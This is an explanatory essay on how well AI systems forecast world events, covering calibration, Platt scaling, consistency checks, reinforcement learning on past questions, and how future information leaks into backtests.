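A practical way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to give the system the fact it missed and ask for a new forecast. If the new forecast is good, the failure was in searching or reading. If the system has the fact and still gives it far too little or too much weight, as with the tariff headlines, the failure is in its judgement.

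### Tacit knowledge and sparse data

Hatch expects AI to forecast very well where data are plentiful and conditions are fairly stable. He thinks the hard cases are geopolitics, policy, emerging technology, strategic risk and the behaviour of institutions, where data are sparse and incentives matter. A forecaster there may have only eight comparable governments, or none, instead of 40. This is why he says that machines look backward.

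The usual explanation for a human advantage in these cases is tacit knowledge, the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience and may never write down. Someone who has sat through many negotiations can often tell a serious threat from a bluff, while a language model has only read about negotiations.

But people's experience also comes from the past. If a situation has no precedent, both people and machines have to reason from loose analogies, and it isn't obvious that people's analogies are better. Hatch himself says that nobody has run a head-to-head contest on the hard cases, so "anyone declaring a winner today is guessing", which applies equally to anyone who says people are better.

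De Neufville used to be more confident that people forecast better than AI. In July 2025, he wrote in "Language Models Still Can't Forecast" that the best models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions". This fitted the evidence at the time, including Lu's comparison of models with expert forecasters. De Neufville also suspected that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem able to produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge.

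By August 2026 he had changed his mind. In "Tetlock Among the Machines", an essay in his newsletter Telling the Future, he explains that AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics ended his doubt that it could produce new insights. He still thinks that AI has worse judgement than people and lacks their tacit knowledge, but he has revised his view of how much judgement matters.

He argues that forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do. Someone with an hour to spend on the coalition question can't read the history of 40 governments, so they rely on a feeling about how stable this one is. An AI agent can read all 40 histories. De Neufville says it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the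 Pope's travel plans.

De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in AI forecasting succeeding, and his examples come from a company he knows well. Hatch has the opposite interest, although his company is also building AI tools. De Neufville's argument is still good when the relevant facts are on record. It is weaker when they aren't, for instance when the outcome depends on what two party leaders have privately promised each other. Most superforecasters wouldn't know about those promises either, though a well-connected person might.

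### What expert reviewers found

Liptay and colleagues provide some of the best evidence about AI's judgement. They asked expert human forecasters to review 130 forecasts by Opus 4.6 that were either among its least accurate or much worse than those of a stronger AI system built by FutureSearch. The reviewers found significant reasoning errors in only 24, and most of the others were good forecasts that turned out badly.

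Some of the 24 errors look like what Hatch describes. The agent applied a base rate too strictly after something had disrupted the process behind it. It also misjudged political and business leaders' incentives and which of them would do what they said.

In the Nigerian case, Opus corrected its mistake about the dates and then forecast a 72% chance of a new strike. It relied heavily on the union president's statement that there would be "no going back" in the next phase. It had also read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's stronger system gave 30%. It noted that the talks were making progress, that the union usually gave the government several weeks' grace after suspending a strike, and that the universities would soon close for Christmas. The two sides signed an agreement on 23 December.

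A Nigerian lecturer would probably know about the weeks of grace and the Christmas closure without looking anything up. This is tacit knowledge, but an AI system was able to take account of it, which is roughly what de Neufville's argument predicts.

The second case concerned a Brazilian bill on recycling and waste. The lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote and never held one, and Opus gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2025. It ran 17 searches but never looked for the obvious reason this time might be different: Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit. The stronger system gave 70%, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. When the researchers ran Opus again, it found out about the summit but raised its forecast only to 35%. Poor research could explain the first forecast, but the second was a failure of judgement.

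Both cases show that Opus could be too backward-looking. Another AI system avoided the error both times, so people aren't the only ones who can avoid it. The cases don't show how often that system makes similar mistakes, because the researchers chose some of the questions for the very reason that it had done better on them. The study reports no human forecasts of the same events, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

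The stronger system's written reasoning focused more often on why its forecast might be wrong. This was among the three most prominent elements in 38% of its forecasts, compared with 10% for Opus. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model made the ratings and the two systems laid out their reasoning differently. Superforecasters recommend this habit, and an AI system can apparently acquire it.

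### Adding a model to a human forecast

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, combining their forecasts should beat using either alone. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of the four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Yet combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

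A less accurate forecaster can still improve a better one's forecasts if it tends to disagree in the right direction. Suppose a market's forecast is 70% for a group of events that happen 65% of the time, and a model's forecast is 40%. The model's error is five times the market's, but moving the market's forecast a fifth of the way towards the model's gives 64%, which is closer to 65% than either forecast.

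The best adjustment depended on how many people had contributed to the existing forecast. It was about 20% of the way towards the models' forecast for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and about 3% for the quarter with the most. If a market's forecast is 70% and the models' forecast is 55%, the combined forecast would be 67% with the 20% adjustment and 69.6% with the 3% adjustment.

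A question can attract few forecasters because it is obscure, even if there is plenty of data on it. Even so, the results count against the view that AI has little to add once people have used their judgement. They also probably understate what current systems can contribute, because Tiwari and colleagues used fairly small open models without search. Bridgewater's system, which could search, got about a third of the weight in the best combination with prices from busy markets. That combination scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the market alone.

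Both results come from forecasts that researchers made after the fact. On a later set of 1,173 questions, Tiwari and colleagues found a gain of similar size but could not rule out that the true gain was zero. They also found that showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved what it could add to that forecast. Someone who wants a second opinion from an AI system should therefore ask for it before mentioning their own forecast.

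## How evidence becomes a calibrated probability

A forecaster can find the right evidence, weigh it sensibly and still give a poor probability. Someone who correctly sees that one government is shakier than another might give them 90% and 60% chances of collapse when 60% and 30% would be right. Poor calibration is a common reason for expecting AI forecasting to lag, and one of the easier ones to test, because we can calculate how much of a Brier score comes from it.

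### Splitting the Brier score

To use the formula, sort the forecasts into groups with the same probability and count how often the events in each group happened. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Both averages weight each group by its number of questions. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the questions.

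Suppose 30% of the events in a set happen, which makes the uncertainty 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Another forecaster says 5% for half the events and 65% for the other half. The first half happen 10% of the time and the second half 50%. This forecaster's calibration error is (0.05² + 0.15²) ÷ 2 = 0.0125, and their discrimination is (0.2² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 = 0.04.

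| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5% and 65% | 0.0125 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.1825 |
| 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The last row shows the second forecaster's score after someone replaces every 5% with 10% and every 65% with 50%. The score improves even though nobody has learned anything new about any single event. (Despite its name, the uncertainty term is not a floor. Perfect foresight would give discrimination of 0.21 and a score of 0.)

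*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) splits a Claude Opus model's Brier score in this way. The model forecast about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that closed after mid-2025, without being able to search. Its score of 0.193 was its calibration error (0.012) minus its discrimination (0.034) plus the uncertainty (0.215). Perfect recalibration would have improved the score only to 0.181. The model's bigger problem was telling likely events from unlikely ones, and its cautious forecasts mostly reflected that.

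In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. The estimates were still informative, because the model solved three of the eight conjectures it had rated at 80% to 89%, but only two of the 42 it had rated at 50% to 59%.

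Applying the formula to the published results gives a calibration error of about 0.267, discrimination of 0.010 and uncertainty of 0.093. Replacing each estimate with the actual success rate for its band would therefore cut the score to about 0.083, only a little better than the 0.093 from always predicting 10%. Even 0.083 is slightly optimistic, because the correction uses the same outcomes that it is scored on. Predicting one's own success is also a different task from predicting an election. But the example shows that a forecaster can score very badly mainly because of an error that someone else could correct.

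### Why language models might be badly calibrated

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This rewards a kind of calibration, since a model that gives 90% to words that appear 60% of the time gets a worse training score. But the probability a model assigns to its next word is different from a probability it writes in a sentence. When it writes "about 70%", it is partly imitating how people write such numbers, including their tendency to use round ones. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 61% of the confidence levels that reasoning models stated were multiples of five.

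Companies then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer answers that sound confident, the model learns to sound confident. The best-known evidence that this further training makes models less calibrated comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model's confidence closely matched how often it was right before this training, but much less closely afterward.

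That result is old and concerns exam questions, whose answers already exist. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five newer models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search. Nel concluded that all five were overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

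The second conclusion probably comes from treating a model's confidence in its answer as its probability of "yes". The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2, which had the worst calibration in the study, gave a number below 50% on only one question. If those numbers had been probabilities of "yes", it would have been predicting "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, because 40% of the events happened. But its answers were right 65% of the time, so it was probably answering "no" to many questions and then giving its confidence in "no".

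A fairer test compares each model's average confidence in its answer, whichever answer it chose, with how often it was right:

| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

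All five models were still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst, and its error was much smaller than the roughly 40 points on Nel's main measure. Nel also suggests that learning to predict text is itself a cause of overconfidence. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4, which was well calibrated until its later training.

AI systems that can search have sometimes been underconfident instead. In one of Metaculus's early comparisons, the Pros were willing to forecast below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. Bridgewater's researchers also noticed that language models hedged towards 50%, and built a correction for this into their forecasting system.

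### Correcting the bias afterwards

The usual correction is Platt scaling. Convert the probability to log-odds (the logarithm of its odds), multiply by one constant, add another, and convert back:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the new odds are 4 to the power of 1.5, which is 8 to 1, or 89%. The same correction turns 20% into 11% and leaves 50% unchanged. If a is less than 1, forecasts move towards 50% instead, which helps if a forecaster is overconfident. The constant b raises or lowers all the forecasts, which helps if a forecaster says "yes" too readily. In the example with two groups, a = 0.62 and b = −0.38 turn 5% and 65% into almost exactly 10% and 50%.

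A developer estimates the two constants from the system's forecasts on questions that have already resolved, then applies them to new ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends the method when a plot of how often events happened against their stated probabilities is shifted or tilted. Metaculus tried Platt scaling on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. It improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, and both gains were statistically significant. The gain on yes-or-no questions is about as large as Bastani and colleagues' estimate of a year of AI progress on ForecastBench, although the questions were different.

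Averaging forecasts makes them too cautious, which is one reason to push the average away from 50%. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each moves to 70%. Their average is 70%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence, and knew they were independent, would multiply the odds and reach 84%. There is less reason to adjust the average of several runs of the same model, because the runs tend to share much of their evidence.

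Recalibrating an AI system's forecasts but not people's can also make the system look unfairly good by comparison. On 177 past Metaculus questions, a system that Phan and colleagues presented in 2024 scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd's, but nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

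Many bot makers also cap their forecasts, for example by lowering anything above 97% to 97%. This limits the damage from rare large errors, such as when a bot mistakes an open question for a resolved one. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, a forecast of 99.9% instead of 97% gains about 3 points if it is right and loses about 340 if it is wrong. The cap therefore improves a bot's average score if more than about one in 116 of its 99.9% forecasts is wrong. On the Brier score, a wrong forecast of 99.9% scores only 0.06 worse than a wrong forecast of 97%, so the cap matters less.

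In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, capping forecasts was the feature that best separated the stronger prize winners from the weaker ones (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). About 47% of the makers of the top 15 bots capped their forecasts, compared with 29% in the bottom half of the winners. But the spring 2026 survey found almost no correlation (r = −0.03). Perhaps bots were making fewer disastrous mistakes by then, or perhaps the autumn result was partly luck. Bots that pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 100% tended to score worse in spring (r = −0.30), though this was not statistically significant either. Metaculus says bot makers give conflicting advice about such corrections.

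Even so, poor calibration alone is a weak reason to expect a long lag. If a system is always too cautious or too confident by about the same amount, a developer with a few hundred resolved questions can remove most of the error in an afternoon, without improving the model itself. For short-range questions of a familiar kind, the outcomes needed for this correction arrive within weeks.

### When the correction fails

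The correction works only if the bias on new questions resembles the bias on old ones. Suppose a system assigns 70% to many events in finance, 80% of which happen, and to equally many in geopolitics, 60% of which happen. Overall, 70% of the events happen, so the system looks calibrated and Platt scaling doesn't change its forecasts. Yet it is underconfident about finance and overconfident about geopolitics, which adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score in each subject. The developer needs a separate correction for each subject.

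That requires far more data. If events given a 70% probability happen 60% of the time, it takes roughly 90 to 100 forecasts for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A developer who wants to correct forecasts separately for ten subjects at three time horizons would need nearly 3,000 resolved forecasts near 70% alone, or would have to assume that some of the biases are similar. For questions that take five years to resolve, the outcomes arrive long after the model is obsolete.

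There is good evidence that the bias varies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that overconfidence differed between sets of questions and grew with difficulty, while models tended to be underconfident on easy questions. This might explain why models seem overconfident without search and underconfident with it, since a question about current events is much harder for a model that can't read the news.

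The bias also depends on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured calibration on multiple-choice questions and found an error of 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, even though the Gemini model had a strong Brier score. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated confidence had almost no relationship to accuracy. Platt scaling could bring all of that model's confidence numbers close to its average accuracy, but it can't make them useful for telling which answers are more likely to be right.

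This limit applies to every forecaster. As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order, so an event that the system wrongly rated as less likely than another is still rated less likely after scaling. If the Claude Opus model that Li and colleagues tested gave a quiet border and a dangerous one the same 20%, Platt scaling would still give them equal probabilities, whatever constants it used.

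Old questions can be misleading too, because the model may remember some of the outcomes from training. Li and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.023 for Claude Opus on events from before 2025, compared with 0.012 on later events. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But a correction estimated from events the model already knows about could easily have the wrong constants for events it doesn't.

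In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) at Bridgewater and MIT applied the fixed factor from Bridgewater's earlier system, the square root of 3 (about 1.73), to a GPT-5.1 forecaster with search. It made the Brier score on ForecastBench questions 1.7% worse. This small deterioration may be chance, but the factor clearly didn't produce the intended improvement. Estimating new constants for GPT-5.1 might have worked better, so the result counts more against reusing an old correction than against Platt scaling itself.

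### Whether related forecasts fit together

A system can be well calibrated on average and still give probabilities that contradict one another. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. We can therefore tell before the election that at least one of the probabilities is wrong.

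The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to make both forecasts 45%. Adding up the squared errors on the two questions shows that this is better whatever happens:

| Result | Total error for 40% and 50% | Total error for 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Candidate wins by 1% to 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Neither | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The guarantee covers only the total. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the true chances were 40% and 30%, the change would worsen a forecast that had been exactly right. The other forecast would improve by more, but that wouldn't help someone who only cared about the 40% one. The arithmetic also can't show which forecast was wrong in the first place, so someone has to look at the reasons behind each.

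Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller model to read the reasons. For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a few related questions, covering cases such as the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 searched for news and forecast each question separately. The smaller model then read all the forecasts and explanations together and revised the forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy on past outcomes and penalised contradictions and unnecessary changes.

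GPT-5.1's original forecasts contradicted one another. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but its totals had a root-mean-square error of about 22 percentage points. For sets of alternatives, the error was about 47 points. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error for opposites by 76%, so most of that error was probably random variation between runs. Averaging cut the squared error for sets of alternatives by only 21%, which suggests a more systematic mistake. For example, if a system consistently gives each of six candidates a 25% chance, the total is 150%, and averaging more runs won't correct it.

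The researchers tested the full method, versions with parts removed, and several simpler alternatives on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. Negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations along chains |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −83% |
| Without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
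| Without the written reasons | −2.7% | −79% |
| Simple average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to remove all contradictions | +4.0% | −100% |

The full method made forecasts both more accurate and more consistent, but the greater consistency seems to explain little of the gain in accuracy. The version without a penalty for contradictions and the version without related questions were both just as accurate. When asked, GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction, but its forecasts got worse. Reading the written reasons mattered most for accuracy. The full method's lead over a simple average of ten runs could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

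Consistency is still useful to anyone who relies on several forecasts at once. A company that plans for both a narrow win and a large one can't use 40% and 50% together. Inconsistency might also help explain the models' poor early scores on ForecastBench's questions about pairs of events, where the probability that both happen must be consistent with the probability of each. But Yuan and colleagues don't report human forecasts on the same related questions, so their results don't show that people are more consistent.

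Consistency checks can also give an early warning of inaccurate forecasts, because a developer can run them today on a forecast about 2030. Paleka and colleagues proposed consistency as a measure of forecasting systems in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), and Yuan and colleagues report that Paleka's team found more consistent systems tended to be more accurate. Passing the checks proves little, though, because a system that gives every event and its opposite 50% never contradicts itself on those pairs. To find out whether a consistent system is also accurate, the developer still has to wait for outcomes.

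## Learning to forecast when outcomes arrive slowly

Waiting for outcomes slows training as well as testing. AI companies have used reinforcement learning to make language models better at maths and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A program can check a sum or run code within seconds, so the model can learn from thousands of attempts in a day, but a forecast gets a single outcome, often months later. Of the usual reasons for expecting AI forecasting to lag, this slow feedback has the clearest mechanism.

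Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. Unlike a correct answer to a maths problem, a perfect forecast of 70% looks wrong three times in ten, when the event doesn't happen. Training then favours whichever attempt gave the event the lowest probability. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) adds that similar events are rare, since US presidential elections, for example, happen only once every four years. It also points out that forecasting questions are easy to get right for bad reasons, because a model that misunderstands an election can still name the winner half the time, while one that misunderstands an equation rarely gets the right number.

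People learn from the same slow and noisy outcomes, though, and someone who forecasts 100 questions a year gets only 100 outcomes a year. Slow feedback therefore removes an advantage that AI has in programming, where it can practise far faster than anyone, but it doesn't put AI at a disadvantage against people.

### Practising on the past

Developers can avoid most of the wait through pastcasting (also called backtesting), which means forecasting events that have already happened using only the information available beforehand. A language model's training data doesn't cover events after a certain date, so developers can use later events, such as last month's news, as forecasting questions.

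Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2024. The developer picks a question that was still open that October, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates by December, and looks up the answer. The model gets the question and some news articles from before October, reasons about them, and states a probability. It does this several times. A program scores each probability against the outcome, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that scored better. The developer can repeat this with thousands of questions in days because the outcomes are already known.

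The usual reward is the Brier score with a minus sign:

reward = −(p − y)²

Here p is the model's probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honest probabilities. Many other plausible rewards don't. Suppose the reward were 1 minus the distance between p and y, and an event had a true chance of 70%. A forecast of 70% would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% would earn 0.70. Training on this reward would teach the model to forecast 0% or 100% even when it was uncertain.

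A logarithmic score like the one Metaculus uses is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more. Mantic tried both and found that training was more stable with the Brier reward, perhaps for this reason. It describes the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published on the website of Thinking Machines, whose training service Mantic used.

A proper reward can still produce an overconfident model if the training method distorts it. A common method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the true chance is 70%, one attempt says 70%, and another says 90%:

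| Outcome | Credit for 70% | Credit for 90% | Credit for 70% after dividing | Credit for 90% after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.04 | +0.04 | −1 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | +0.16 | −0.16 | +1 | −1 |
| Average over both | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The division makes a large penalty for a confident mistake count no more than a small gain for a confident success, so training favours a forecast of 90% instead of the honest 70% it would otherwise favour.

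Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The standard method produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Leaving out the division cut that share to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes switched to Chinese or wrote gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for both. They also showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned how the event turned out.

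### What the training achieved

The table shows three results. All are developers' own figures, and no independent group has confirmed them on live questions.

| Model trained | Test questions | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market: 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
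| gpt-oss-120b | Metaculus bot tournament, Q2 2025 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Best general models: slightly lower |

(The first two rows are Brier scores, where lower is better. The third uses Metaculus's baseline score, where higher is better, always saying 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100.)

The first row is from Turtel and colleagues, most of whom work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models. They trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 software-generated ones. The training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. But the score of 0.190 comes from combining seven runs, which improves scores even without training. The best model trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199 in a single run, about the same as o1.

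The second row is also from Lightning Rod. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 questions from news articles and trained a model that beat one seven times its size. Taking the median of seven runs of the untrained model improved its score only from 0.247 to 0.239, so averaging can't explain this result.

Calibration might explain much of the trained model's lead, however. The larger model's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 19 percentage points on average, so the average squared difference must be at least 0.19², or 0.036. Removing this error would lower the larger model's score from 0.211 to 0.175 or less, slightly better than the trained model's 0.179. In practice, recalibration would remove only part of the error, and it would improve the trained model too, but a fairer comparison would have applied Platt scaling to both models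 first.

Mantic's result, in the third row, is roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. On the scale of Metaculus's peer score, that is a gain of 5 points, about as much as simple bots gain from five or six months of better models. The model trained on about 10,000 questions, with a research summary for each. A version without Mantic's research and forecasting tools gained only 3 baseline points instead of 7, and even after training it forecast worse than the untrained model with those tools.

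Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test covered the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but the research summary for a training question from autumn 2025 could easily mention what had happened in May. Mantic doesn't explain how it dealt with this overlap, so some of the gain may come from knowledge of the test period.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) were more careful about dates. They turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 training questions, all from before May 2025, and tested their model on 302 questions from May to August. They gave it news articles only up to a month before each question resolved. Most questions asked for a name or place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, which makes a lucky guess much less likely than on a yes-or-no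 question. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, though some larger models gave the right answer more often.

These questions needed a different reward. The model gives an answer and its probability q of being right. Under a Brier-style reward, it gets 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is c and it reports q = c, its expected reward is c². For a guess with a 10% chance, that is 0.01, hardly better than the 0 it gets for not guessing. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With an extra point for every right answer, the expected reward for the same guess rises to 0.11, and a model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its real chance of being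 right.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) reports training a model to search as well as to forecast. Training on just over 2,100 Polymarket questions improved the model's calibration by 30% to 40% and cut its searches per attempt from 3.8 to 2.25. By the developers' own figures, it also beat four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. But its Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so beating those models didn't take much forecasting skill.

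Training can't replace information either. Wang and colleagues tested two models that were trained to give calibrated probabilities but couldn't use search. Both scored about the same as a constant forecast of 50%.

Lee and colleagues suggest training partly on market prices to avoid some of the noise in outcomes. Suppose a certain kind of event has a true chance of 70% and the market always prices it at 75%. A single outcome, 0 or 1, is much further from 70% than the price is. But the average of many outcomes gets closer, and after about 84 events its expected squared error is smaller than the market's. Prices are therefore better training targets for rare kinds of events, while outcomes are better for common ones. A model trained only on prices would also learn the market's mistakes, so it would have little chance of beating the market.

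### How the future leaks into the past

Pastcasting gives a fair score only if the outcome hasn't leaked to the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen.

One is the model's own memory. Companies publish a date when a model's training data ends, but they mean it as a rough guide for users. GPT-4o's official date was October 2023, and it normally denied knowing when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka's team told it that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (It might have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October.)

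Some researchers have tried instructing models to ignore later information from their training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, some of which had resolved before the models' training data ended and some after. Without this instruction, the models were much more accurate on the questions that resolved before the cutoff. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed only 48% of that gap in Brier scores, and only a third of it in politics and geopolitics, where news coverage is heaviest.

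The problem didn't show in the models' written reasoning, over 98% of which contained no reference to anything after 2022. The models that companies had trained most heavily to reason made the fewest references to later events but had the largest remaining gaps. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended earlier. The two were about equally accurate on questions that neither could have seen.

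That doesn't prove that DeepSeek remembered the outcomes, because a model also knows more about the background to events near the end of its training data, which is a legitimate advantage in ordinary forecasting. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models questions that had all resolved after their training data ended, so none could have remembered an answer. Four of them still did better relative to the crowd on the older questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points, which is close to the 0.068 gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1. Clearly, telling a model to forget doesn't work, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap comes from remembering outcomes and how much from background knowledge.

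To separate the two, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in accuracy at the date when the training data ends, because background knowledge fades gradually while memory of outcomes stops. Alternatively, they compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the outcomes. They found a jump of this kind in one case and no significant leakage in five other models that the simple before-and-after test would have flagged. (Stadie also co-wrote the report on Bridgewater's forecasting system, which relies on backtests.)

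Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose an event happened, and a model that would otherwise have given it a 40% chance gives it 70% because of a vague memory. The memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth but cuts the error, measured by Brier score, by three-quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. The effect is largest for surprising events that got a lot of coverage, because the forecast would have been poor without the memory and the memory is strong.

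Search engines are another source of leaks. They let users exclude pages published after a certain date, but websites update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the winner of that October's Nobel Peace Prize. Search rankings can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages dated before December 2018 ranked pages about the city's virology institute highly, though few people outside the field had heard of it then.

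Bridgewater's researchers estimate in *AIA Forecaster* that about 1.65% of their system's search results contained later information. At that rate, a forecast that drew on 20 independent results would have a 28% chance of including at least one leak. Screening every page is possible but expensive. Wang and colleagues had a language model check 302,561 web pages and withhold 16% of them. When they rechecked about 3,000 decisions more thoroughly, they found that 0.5% of the pages had been let through despite containing later information.

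The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2025 asks a model to pretend it is 2021 and forecast whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the model can infer that the answer is no, because nobody in 2025 could have known that it was yes. Paleka's team found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another.

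Questions that software writes from news articles have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Such flaws also affect training. Over 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer in their text, and a model trained on the unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting.

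### Claims of parity from past events

In 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed that their system, 539, was a superhuman forecaster. Their evidence was the test on 177 past Metaculus questions, in which the system slightly outperformed the crowd only after recalibration. Lee and colleagues treat this claim as the main example of a wave of overoptimistic claims from that year. Critics of those studies found samples that were too small, questions whose outcomes might have been in the models' training data, and search results published after the events being forecast.

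Live tests from the same period make the claim very hard to believe. The best AI systems only matched the public's median forecast on ForecastBench and did clearly worse than the Pros on Metaculus. These tests covered different systems from the one in the claim, but a superhuman forecaster would have been far better than anything in those contests.

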